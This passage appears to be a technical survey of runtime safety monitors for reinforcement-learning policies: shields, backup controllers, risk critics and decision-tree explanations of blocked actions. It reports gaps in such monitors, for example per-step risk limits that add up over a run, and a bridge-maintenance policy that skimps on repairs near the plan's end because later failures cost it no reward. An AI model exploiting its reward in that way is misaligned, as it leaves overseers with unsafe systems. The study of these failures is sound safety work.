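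Since the finding doesn't identify a better treatment, Gross suggests retraining the policy to rely less on the previous dose. An engineer could instead propose a different treatment and test it as in the platelet study, but the model has little information about unusual treatments. If doctors gave a treatment fewer than about 20 times in a particular state, Choudhary and colleagues assigned it the average outcome of the better-documented treatments in that state. For example, if a state has two well-documented treatments with survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, every rare treatment in that state gets 0.85. Storm would compute this number exactly, but it wouldn't reflect the proposed treatment's actual effect. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

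### A bias towards one bridge

A policy can also give too much weight to one part of a system. In a model of three bridges that share a repair budget, Gross trained a policy with a 3.55% chance of letting a bridge fail within 20 years, although the best possible policy has no risk of failure. The deterioration rates are largely artificial, so these figures don't describe real bridges.

To see which inputs mattered, Gross measured how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in each one. When bridge 2 was in poor condition and the others were in good condition, the output still responded most strongly to the condition of bridge 1. When bridge 3 was in poor condition instead, its condition ranked only sixth among the inputs.

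However, a policy's strong response to an input does not necessarily affect safety. Reducing the detailed condition rating of bridge 1 to three broad grades left the failure risk almost unchanged, moving it from 3.547% to 3.542%. But when Gross changed the year given to the policy so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan, the failure risk rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to save on repairs near the end of the plan because failures after year 20 do not reduce its reward.

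Gross proposes retraining with a reward that penalizes neglect of the worst bridge, or with a network designed to treat the bridges alike. A monitor would instead need a specific repair to substitute. It could replace every minor repair with a major one, but Gross tested only how this change affects the budget. The chance of using up the budget rose from about 1 in a million to 22 in a million, so the budget could easily cover the extra work. The paper does not report whether the change made the bridges less likely to fail.

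## A shield that explains its blocks with decision trees

The blood bank and intensive care studies examine the decisions of a finished policy. A shield's list of permitted actions comes from the environment model alone, so it applies to any policy. These lists can be very long, with 232,216 entries for a simulated three-lane highway. Rieder and colleagues turn them into decision trees so that an operator can see why the shield blocked an action.

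### From hardware to learning agents

Shields predate their use in reinforcement learning. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) developed them for reactive systems, which continually respond to inputs, and tested them on two hardware designs. They argued that even a complex system usually has only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to write down. A shield has to enforce only those properties, so an engineer can build one without analyzing the whole system.

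*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. Its algorithm combines the safety requirement and a rough model of the environment into a game. The environment may do anything the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the requirement. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid losing afterwards, whatever the environment does.

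One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, while 0 to 1 liter per second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters. This prevents the kind of early mistake that Gross and Spieker's one-step method misses.

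This kind of shield ignores probabilities, so it blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every action carries some risk, it may block them all. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore compared the risk of each action with that of the safest action in the same state and blocked those that were much riskier. A single threshold sets how much riskier an action may be, and an operator can change it while the system is running.

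Rieder and colleagues build on this work but use a fixed risk threshold for all states. A relative rule that permits up to twice the lowest available risk would allow a risk of 0.2 when the safest action has a risk of 0.1, but no risk when the safest action has none. A fixed threshold of 0.15 would allow risks up to 0.15 in both states. A fixed threshold may leave some states with no acceptable action, so it needs a separate rule for them.

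### Choosing another action

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is not permitted. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-shield works with a policy that has finished training. The policy receives the state as usual and needs no information about the shield.

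A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement, since several actions may be permitted. In the simplest version that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the shield uses an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance for each situation. They also suggest having the agent rank several actions. The shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one, and uses its own choice only if every ranked action is unsafe. Another option, from Könighofer and colleagues, is to pick a safe action similar to the original. If the policy chooses at random among several actions, the shield can remove the forbidden ones and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

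Substituting a similar action may keep the agent close to its intended path, while substituting the next action in the policy's ranking uses what the policy has learned about reward. A fixed response such as braking uses neither the intended path nor the ranking, but is easier to test in advance. For a trained policy that ranks all its actions, a post-shield that uses the ranking chooses the same action as a pre-shield. The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding matters more during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports better results for pre-shielded agents in simulated control tasks.

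A shield using the ranking would check the second choice before accepting it and move on to the third if necessary, unlike the second-choice rule tried on the cleaning robot. It would also check the robot's next decision, even in a state the original policy never reached, because its list covers the whole model.

The need to cover the whole model is also the main drawback. Könighofer and colleagues make the model smaller by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. They report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

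### Four classes of state

Rieder and colleagues define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there within h steps:

risk(s, h) = min over all policies of P(violation within h steps, starting in s).

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, with one step fewer remaining:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all s′.

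Without a limit on the number of steps, the first quantity is the x_min from the cleaning-robot example, so both formulas assume that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action.

Given a risk threshold ε, every state belongs to one of four classes:

- **Safe:** every action has a risk of at most ε.
- **Critical:** some actions have a risk of at most ε and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds ε, but no violation has occurred yet.
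- **Unsafe:** the violation has already occurred.

The shield permits every action with a risk of at most ε. In a dangerous state, it permits only the action with the lowest risk.

In the treatment model from the first section, a threshold of 0.2 makes state 0 critical. State 1 is labelled safe at that threshold, even though one patient in five dies there, but lowering the threshold to 0.15 changes its label to dangerous. An operator who sees the label "safe" therefore needs to know the threshold.

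### Three levels of explanation

A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether a distance is less than 5 meters. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the answer. Rieder and colleagues produce three trees, each answering a more specific question than the last. They call them Levels 1, 2 and 3, but the descriptive names "state tree", "action tree" and "consequence tree" are easier to follow.

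In the introductory example, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. The car's policy selects keeping the current speed, and the shield blocks this. The state tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance to the object is between 3 and 10 meters. The action tree shows that only braking is permitted because the distance is less than 5 meters. At a greater distance, the car could also have kept its speed. The consequence tree shows that if the car kept its speed now, it would move to position 5 and from there hit the object within two steps, even if it braked.

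An algorithm learns the state tree before deployment from the classes of all the states in the model, and the tree must classify every one of those states correctly. The designer can add custom measurements for the tests, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each critical or dangerous leaf of the state tree gets its own action tree, which the system learns only when someone requests it.

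To make the consequence tree, the system builds a Markov chain in which the agent takes the blocked action in the current state and the safest available action everywhere else. It then collects paths to a violation, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Paths with the same beginning share a branch.

Rieder and colleagues illustrate this in Frozen Lake, the icy grid with holes, where each move has a 5% chance of going in a different direction. With a threshold of 0.075 and no limit on steps, the shield blocks a move north at position (6, 7) because the paths in the consequence tree that end in a hole have a total probability of 0.08.

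The full risk of moving north could be much higher than 0.08, because the collection stops as soon as it has enough paths to justify the block. An operator who wants to know whether the move was slightly or extremely dangerous needs the risk that the model checker has already computed for it.

Rieder and colleagues' definition of the Markov chain also has a small problem. If the agent returns to its starting position, it has to take the blocked action again. This can happen on a slippery grid, so the collected paths may include the consequences of repeating the mistake. The shield's risk calculation assumes that the agent makes the mistake only once.

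### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on highway driving and on steering an aircraft along the centerline of a taxiway. In the highway cases, the car must keep a safe distance of 20 meters from other vehicles, and it either drives at a fixed speed or can accelerate and brake. The table lists the number of entries in the shield's lookup table and the number of nodes in each kind of tree. Each node is either a test or an answer.

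| Test case | Lookup table | One tree for the whole shield | State tree | Action tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

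Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. In the largest highway case, a single tree is already about 400 times smaller than the lookup table. Splitting it into a state tree and an action tree reduces the number of nodes needed to explain one situation from 555 to about 102. (An appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, just under 70 nodes for the state tree and an average of 36 for the action trees, but the total is similar.)

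Splitting helps much less in the simpler cases. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the single tree has 7 nodes and the two-part explanation has 10. The two-part explanation is also slightly larger for three lanes at a fixed speed and for taxiing on slippery ground. In these cases, an engineer could show the operator the whole shield as one tree.

The averages can also hide large trees. In the two-lane case with variable speed, one action tree has 81 nodes, while all the others are small. An operator in a situation that tree covers gets an explanation about 70% as large as the 113-node tree for the whole shield.

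In Frozen Lake, the researchers generated ten random maps for each of several grid sizes, up to 50 × 50. The trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the map but grew when coverage was 20%. Holes close together turn some critical states into dangerous ones, which makes the boundary between the two classes harder to describe. The method may therefore produce its longest explanations in the most hazardous environments.

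Computing the shields on a laptop took between 0.1 and 50 seconds for the highway and an average of 15.4 seconds for the largest Frozen Lake cases. The state tree for the largest highway case took 17.4 seconds according to the appendix, though the main text gives this time for the three-lane case with fixed speed. Action trees for the largest case took up to 3.6 seconds on average. The shield can block an action without these trees, so the delay doesn't affect safety. But a car traveling at 25 meters per second covers 90 meters in 3.6 seconds, so a driver would get the explanation after the event unless the system had prepared the action trees in advance. It can do this because each one covers a whole leaf of the state tree.

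### What the trees leave unexplained

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree. They did not test whether people understood the trees, and they list a user study as future work. For several reasons, fewer nodes may not always make an explanation easier to understand.

To understand a single block, a reader follows only one path through each tree. If the trees were perfectly balanced, that would take about eight tests in the 555-node tree, and nine or ten in total in the 57-node and 45-node trees. Real trees are rarely balanced, and the paper does not report path lengths, but the fivefold reduction in nodes may save a reader little work. The main benefit could be that the state tree gives a meaningful intermediate answer, such as "critical", where many readers might stop.

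An engineer reviewing the whole shield has to read every action tree, and each critical or dangerous leaf needs its own. In the largest highway case, if there were twelve action trees of average size, the total would be about 600 nodes, more than in the single tree. Rieder and colleagues don't report how many action trees there are.

The size of a tree also depends on the measurements the designer supplies. One test in the highway trees uses the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, minus the 20-meter safety distance. This can replace several simpler tests, but the reader has to understand the formula. Another measurement gives the distance to the vehicle in the same lane and is set to 100 if there is none. In the two-lane case, a large value in the action tree indicates that the car is in the left lane. A reader unfamiliar with this convention could easily misread the test.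 For the largest highway case, the researchers say another well-chosen measurement would make the tree much smaller, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the driving problem.

The trees explain only the shield. In the car example, they show why keeping the same speed is dangerous but not why the policy selected that action. The policy may have ignored the object, or the reward for speed may have outweighed the risk. The trees also do little to explain why the replacement is better. The action tree shows that braking is permitted but doesn't compare its risk with that of keeping the same speed. The shield has both numbers, so this comparison would be easy to add. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that arises before a shield is built, which is explaining why no shield can exist for a particular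 safety requirement.

Errors in the environment model affect both the shield and its explanations. In the largest highway case, the shield allowed no risk, yet the car crashed a few times during training because the model did not match the simulator exactly. An operator investigating such a crash would find that the shield had permitted the car's actions, and nothing in the trees would indicate that the model was wrong.

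The agents in these experiments also trained with the shield in place, so the results do not show how much risk the shield would remove from a policy trained without it, or how much reward that policy would lose.

### Small risks add up over a run

Even with a perfect model, an agent can stay within the limit at every step and exceed it over the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which action A is always safe and action B leads to a violation with probability 0.1. The total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If no violation occurs, the shield permits B again for the same reason. An agent that takes B all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

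With the Frozen Lake threshold of 0.075, ten independent choices at the limit give a total risk of

1 − (1 − 0.075)¹⁰ ≈ 0.54.

This is a worst case, since the agent has to keep choosing actions right at the threshold. To keep the total below 0.075 over ten such choices, the threshold would have to be about 0.008. But a threshold that low would also block actions in runs where the agent takes only one risk. The highway and taxiing shields don't have this problem because they use a threshold of zero. If the agent starts in a state with no risk and the model is correct, every permitted action leads to another state with no risk.

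Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how often this happens. They tested several shields in four simulated environments, including drone delivery and power management. Each environment was tested with three agents (one that ignored safety, one trained to be cautious and one that acted at random) and three limits on total risk. A shield that judged each action separately exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power-management task, it permitted almost every action that the agent ignoring safety chose, and the risk stayed at 0.479 even when the limit was 0.01.

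They also proved that no shield can solve the problem perfectly for every policy. Suppose the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a bad action that always causes a violation, and the total risk must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, which meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. The shield can't distinguish these policies when the agent takes the bad action, because each run shows the agent's behavior in only one room. If the shield permits the bad action in both rooms, it allows the second policy, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

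An engineer can avoid this problem for a trained policy, because the policy's choice in the other room is known. The engineer can build the Markov chain induced by the policy and the shield together and compute the total risk, as Gross and Spieker did for their overrides. If the risk is too high, the engineer can lower the threshold and repeat the calculation, but the result applies only to that policy.

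Heck and colleagues instead designed shields that use the history of the run to guarantee that any policy stays within the risk limit. One version starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each run, it also permits the blocked actions that would keep the total risk within the limit even for the worst policy it would allow. This shield needed up to 432 megabytes of additional memory but handled at least 700 decisions per second. It can also be unnecessarily strict. In one drone task, a cautious agent had a risk of 0.014 without a shield, far below the limit of 0.2, yet the shield permitted only about 81% of its choices.

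A shield that uses history is harder to explain with the trees of Rieder and colleagues. It may permit an action in one run and block it from the same state in another. A tree that tests only the current state can't account for the difference, so the explanation would also have to include what happened earlier in the run.

Heck and colleagues also tested a shield that guarantees that the limit holds using only the current state. Such a shield would be easier to turn into a tree. In the power-management task, it permitted about as many actions as the comparable shield with memory, and sometimes more. But in the smaller drone task, with an agent that ignored safety and a limit of 0.2, it permitted only 24% of the agent's choices, compared with 66% for the shield with memory.

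## Backup policies that take over when recovery is at risk

Rieder and colleagues' shields can list every permitted action because they have a complete environment model. An older kind of monitor needs no such list. Before each action, it checks whether a simpler, trusted backup controller could still rescue the system afterwards.

### From fighter jets to neural networks

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a primary controller's commands during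 operation and changes them when safety requires it. The primary controller can be a person or a neural network. Because the mechanism does not depend on how that controller works, engineers can replace the controller without verifying the mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller runs the system until a decision module hands control to a simpler baseline controller, the backup policy. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, and does not have to do the advanced controller's job.

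Later versions of Simplex relax its original rules. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to a neural network once it is safe, and retrains the network during operation. Simplex also normally requires an advance proof that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The resulting system provably prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though its neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

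All these designs must switch to the backup policy before recovery becomes impossible. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated the requirement to avoid hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the requirement now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep meeting it.

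### Testing whether the backup can recover

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. One of its test tasks is cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged to its top. The agent violates safety if the pole leans more than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) or the cart moves too far from the center.

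The method starts with a control invariant set, a group of states in which suitable commands can keep the system forever. For cart-pole, this is a region around the upright, stationary position. The backup policy must be able to keep the system in this region despite small disturbances. It is a simple formula,

u = u_eq − K(x − x_eq),

where x is the current state, x_eq the balanced state, u_eq the command that maintains balance and K a set of fixed weights. If the pole leans 0.15 radians to the left and is swinging back at 0.3 radians per second, with the cart still and centered, Goodall and Belardinelli's weights give a command of −0.56. The cart pushes left with 56% of its maximum force to get back under the pole.

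The policy may leave the invariant set as long as the backup can bring the system back. Before each action, the monitor predicts what would happen if the policy took that action and the backup then took over for up to N steps (20 by default). It permits the action if the predicted states stay within the safety limits and end in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup acts immediately. A smaller N makes each check faster but gives the backup less time to bring the system back, so the monitor may block more actions.

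An invented case, calculated with the standard cart-pole equations and steps of 0.02 seconds, illustrates the test. The cart is still and centered, and the pole leans 0.16 radians to the right and is falling at 0.6 radians per second. The policy proposes a full push to the left, which would make the pole fall faster. After one step, the angle would be 0.172 radians. The backup would then push right with full force, but the angle would still reach 0.205 on the third step and 0.214 on the fourth, so the proposed action fails the test. If the backup pushes right immediately instead, the pole turns back at about 0.182 radians.

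A monitor that looked only one step ahead could not distinguish these actions. The pole's angle after one step is 0.172 in both cases, because a push changes its speed before its angle.

### How uncertainty changes the decision

Without the cart-pole equations, the monitor learns to predict the system's movements with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give both a best estimate and a range for each prediction. The range is wide where there is little data. The monitor carries this uncertainty forward over several predicted steps to get a region of likely states for each step. Every region must lie within the safety limits, and the last must also lie within the invariant set.

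Suppose the policy in the invented case proposes no push at all. The best estimate is that the pole turns back at 0.197 radians, which is within the limit. But the default setting adds a margin of 3.82 standard deviations, so the monitor requires

0.197 + 3.82σ ≤ 0.2095,

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted angle. If σ is 0.002, the upper end of the range is 0.205, and the action passes if the rest of the path does too. If σ is 0.004, the upper end is 0.212, and the monitor blocks the action. More data can therefore turn a blocked action into a permitted one without any change in the policy or the cart.

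### From one step to a whole run

The method allows a small probability εₜ that recovery fails at step t. The probability of a violation over the whole run is at most the sum of these tolerances:

ε = ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T.

A tolerance of 0.0001 at each of 200 steps adds up to 0.02, which gives the 98% safety bound that Goodall and Belardinelli report for cart-pole. (A caption gives the tolerance as 0.00001, but that would produce a bound of 99.8%.) For a run with no fixed end, the tolerances can shrink over time so that their sum stays finite.

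This budget addresses the problem of small permitted risks adding up. Strict tolerances also take little computation to check. Reducing the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 increases the required margin only from about 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations. Checking a tolerance of 0.0001 by random simulation would take about 46,000 samples per decision.

The proof assumes that every run starts in the invariant set, that the backup can keep the system there, and that the system responds smoothly to commands. It also assumes that the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the predicted states roughly follow a normal distribution.

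Some of these assumptions are hard to meet. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the dynamics as unknown, but they computed the backup and the invariant set from the simulator's equations. An engineer without those equations would need another way to build a trustworthy backup. The learned model also needs time to become accurate, and violations occurred early in training while it was still inaccurate. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions from step 12 to step 20 all failed a test for normality, although the researchers note that the sampling method may have contributed.

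The proof also has a gap. It assumes each region contains at least 99.99% of the probability, but Goodall and Belardinelli set the region's size with a formula for a single variable. In cart-pole's four dimensions, a region with a radius of 3.82 standard deviations contains only about 99.4%. The chance of crossing any one limit at any one step is still below 1 in 10,000, but the proof does not add up these chances over several limits and all the steps of a recovery. The 98% bound may therefore be too optimistic, although the measured results were better than 98%.

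### What the experiments show

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with three other methods in the table below. DMPS, another shield with a backup, was given the exact equations and a noise-free version of each task. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no model or backup and relied on training alone to limit violations. Each entry gives the average reward at the end of training, followed by the share of runs without a violation.

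| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0 (1.000) | 200.0 (1.000) | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) |
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
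| Hopper | 1000 (1.000) | 1000 (1.000) | 1005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The shield had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten tasks, but how much reward it gave up varied widely. When the cart had to move as well as balance, CPO earned about five times as much reward as the shield and was safe in 98% of runs, the same level that the shield's bound guarantees. However, CPO has no such guarantee in advance, and it did worse on other tasks.

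Goodall and Belardinelli count seven tasks in which the shield earned the highest reward among methods with no violations, but two of these were ties. One tie was on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The invariant set was so small that nearly every state seemed unrecoverable, so the shield overrode the policy at every step. The perfect safety score came entirely from the backup holding the robot upright.

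Speed may also be a problem. In a timing comparison for cart-pole, choosing an action with N = 20 took 1.65 seconds. If this is the time for a single decision, it is about 80 times too long for a system that acts every 0.02 seconds.

The shield was active throughout training, but the researchers also ran the learned policy without it after each update. This comparison comes close to showing how the shield would work on a finished policy. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe without the shield, so the shield was preventing violations that the policy would otherwise have caused. However, the policy had learned from data collected under the shield. To protect a policy trained elsewhere, an engineer would first have to train the Gaussian processes on suitable data from the same system.

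### Learning the backup from past failures

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) learned the backup policy from examples of violations, which avoided the need for equations. To collect examples for the navigation tasks, they steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle from different starting points. They then trained two networks on the data. A risk critic estimates how dangerous an action is, and a recovery policy learns to choose actions the critic rates as less dangerous. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds the risk threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

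The critic's estimate is a discounted probability, so it gives less weight to violations further in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a certain crash ten steps away produces an estimate of only 0.35. A threshold that looks strict could therefore let the agent get close to danger before the recovery policy takes over.

In six simulated tasks, the system achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot avoiding obstacles, it achieved about three times as many. These figures count successes and violations throughout training, so they do not measure how well the system would protect a finished policy. However, performance fell only moderately when the researchers stopped updating the critic and recovery policy after initial training, which suggests that an engineer could prepare both in advance for use with a finished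 policy.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor then, which would help only if enough time remained. The recovery test in the Gaussian process shield addresses this problem by permitting an action only if the backup is likely to succeed afterwards.

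### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

In a second study, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy as Recovery RL does but define safety by what the backup can do on its own, assuming it takes over permanently after the proposed action. The critic in Recovery RL instead estimates the risk of the ordinary policy and the backup acting together.

Suppose an action has a 3% chance of causing a violation immediately. Otherwise it leads to a state where the policy would take a 9% risk, while the backup could avoid all risk. The total risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.09, or about 12%, if the policy continues, but 3% if the backup takes over. At a threshold of 10%, Recovery RL would block the action and RECREG would permit it. RECREG interferes less here, but if the threshold stays at 10%, it would also permit the 9% risk in the next state, for a total of about 12%.

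Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use a separate threshold for each step and require the thresholds to add up to no more than the total limit. Their theorem also allows the backup to have a risk up to that limit at the start, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the threshold is 5% at each of two steps. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, and the policy then takes an action with a risk of 4%. This meets the theorem's conditions, but the total risk is about 12.6%. The guarantee would hold if the backup's initial risk also counted against the limit.

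RECREG can enforce requirements that depend on the order or timing of events. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one requirement is that it surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The current screen may not show whether the submarine is about to break this rule, so Goodall and Belardinelli represent the rule as a finite automaton, a small set of stages that here works like a counter. Combining the automaton's stage with the game state turns the rule into an ordinary requirement to avoid certain states.

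If the designer knows the exact transition probabilities, RECREG can calculate the risk by model checking. Otherwise it can estimate the probabilities from experience or learn the risk directly, but the guarantee then depends on accurate estimates. In four small tasks with known probabilities, safety ranged from 95.1% to 100%. The lowest figure was below its target of 96%, but within the margin of error.

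In Seaquest, a neural-network version of RECREG earned more reward than the compared methods and had a low violation rate. An agent with no safety method also had few violations of a second requirement, which included avoiding enemies and not running out of oxygen, because these rules largely describe good play. The backup and ordinary policies trained together in Seaquest, while in the four small tasks RECREG computed the backup in advance from the known probabilities.

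### A simpler rule, tested on finished policies

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, use a much simpler check. Their policies choose both a command and how long to hold it, so that the controller has to communicate less often. For a pole, the monitor predicts the angle at the end of the chosen interval τ from its current angle q, speed q̇ and acceleration q̈:

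predicted angle = q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈.

If the predicted angle is beyond a threshold, the monitor replaces the policy's command with the backup command −Kx and shortens the interval to its minimum. The researchers set the threshold low enough that the backup's response to the angle stays within the available force, but the monitor does not predict a full recovery. With Goodall and Belardinelli's weights for cart-pole, the threshold would be below about 0.137 radians, well inside the 0.2095 limit.

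The check is fast but has a weaker guarantee. In a simplified model of three of the four test systems, no backup command moves the system further from balance, as measured by a combination of all its variables. The angle could still increase temporarily and cross its limit. For the fourth system, a drone moving in three dimensions, even this guarantee did not hold at the chosen minimum interval.

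Haroon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about policies that have already been trained. They changed the mass of each system by up to 30% without retraining the policy. When they reduced the cart-pole's mass by 30%, the monitor overrode 13.91% of decisions and every run finished safely. But they had trained these policies with the override active. When they trained cart-pole policies without it, the average interval between commands fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds.

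None of the four studies in the table below added a backup to a policy that had trained without one.

| System | Source of the backup | When the policy may act | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Gaussian process shield | Formula based on known equations | The backup is predicted to return to the invariant set | End of training, with and without the shield |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Learned from examples of violations | The combined risk of policy and backup is low enough | Counts during training |
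| Goodall and Belardinelli, RECREG | Computed or learned | The risk with the backup in control is low enough | Mainly the end of training |
| Haroon and colleagues | Formula based on known equations | The next predicted angle is within a threshold | Finished policies that trained with the override |

### Turning a failed recovery into an explanation

None of these four systems explains in words why the backup took over. The F-16 pilot got more information, from spoken cockpit warnings of "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The Gaussian process monitor already computes enough for a similar message that explains both the danger and why the substitute action is better. In the invented cart-pole case, it could display: "If the cart pushes left now, the pole will pass its 12-degree limit in four steps, even with the backup pushing right at full force. If the backup acts now, the pole will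 turn back at about 10 degrees."

The message would need careful wording, because a predicted failure to recover does not always mean that an accident was about to happen. The prediction covers what the backup would do after the policy's action, and the policy itself might have done better. In Hopper, the backup was so limited that "the robot was about to fall" would often have been false. "The backup might not be able to recover from this action" would be more accurate.

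An operator would also need to know which part of the test failed. If the best estimate of the path crosses a safety limit, that suggests the action is dangerous. If only the uncertain range around the estimate crosses the limit, that suggests a need for more data. If the path stays within every limit but doesn't reach the invariant set in time, a longer prediction or a better backup may be needed. A single picture of the predicted path could hide these differences.

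The path also doesn't show why the policy proposed the action or how much the override reduces reward. The reduction can be large, as it was in the moving cart-pole task.

The other systems have less to display. Haroon and colleagues' monitor has one predicted angle and a threshold, and a risk critic provides only a number unless the system also predicts future states. RECREG could display a message about the past, such as "The submarine picked up a diver 22 steps ago and must surface within 8 more." Without that message, an operator might see the submarine turn towards the surface with plenty of oxygen and no enemies nearby, and reasonably conclude that the backup had made a mistake. The neural-network version infers this history without tracking the automaton's stage, so a designer would have to run the automaton alongside it to produce the message.

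## Learned risk estimates that explain and patch a navigation agent

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds a risk critic's estimates to a diagram of the agent's behavior and uses the same critic to determine when a safety policy should take over. The method detects failures, explains them and substitutes safer actions. It learns from records of the agent's runs, so it needs no environment model.

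### Two critics for a fixed policy

The test tasks, Navigation 2 and Maze, come from the Recovery RL study by Thananjeyan and colleagues. The agent is a point that moves on a plane and observes only its own position. It has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle, a wall or the edge of the area, and a collision ends the run. The policy was trained with soft actor-critic, a common method that encourages exploration by rewarding some randomness in the agent's actions, and then kept fixed. The results below are for Navigation 2.

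Shefin and colleagues add two neural networks. The task critic estimates the future reward of taking an action and then following the policy, and the risk critic estimates the future safety cost of doing so. Both learn from recorded steps, so they need no access to the policy's internals.

A recorded step contains a state s, the action a, the next state s′ and a cost c, which is 1 if s is a collision and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the standard training target for a risk critic Q:

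target = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′), averaged over the policy's choices of a′ in s′.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the policy is heading straight for a wall. The target is 1 at the collision, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. Training moves the critic's estimates towards these targets, so high estimates gradually spread backwards from the wall. A higher γ spreads them further, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, they cover so much of the area that safe and unsafe positions become hard to distinguish.

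The training loss printed in the xSRL paper leaves out both the cost and the discount:

½ · (Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a′))².

A critic that gave every action the same risk, whether 0 or 0.7, would minimize this loss, and collisions would have no influence. This is probably a printing error, since Shefin and colleagues describe risk values that rise and fall during a run, and they introduce the formula in nearly the same words that Thananjeyan and colleagues use for the complete version. Shefin and colleagues' definition of risk has a similar error, repeating the current step's cost where each later step's cost should appear. Anyone rebuilding the system from the paper should use the standard target.

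### Drawing the policy as a graph

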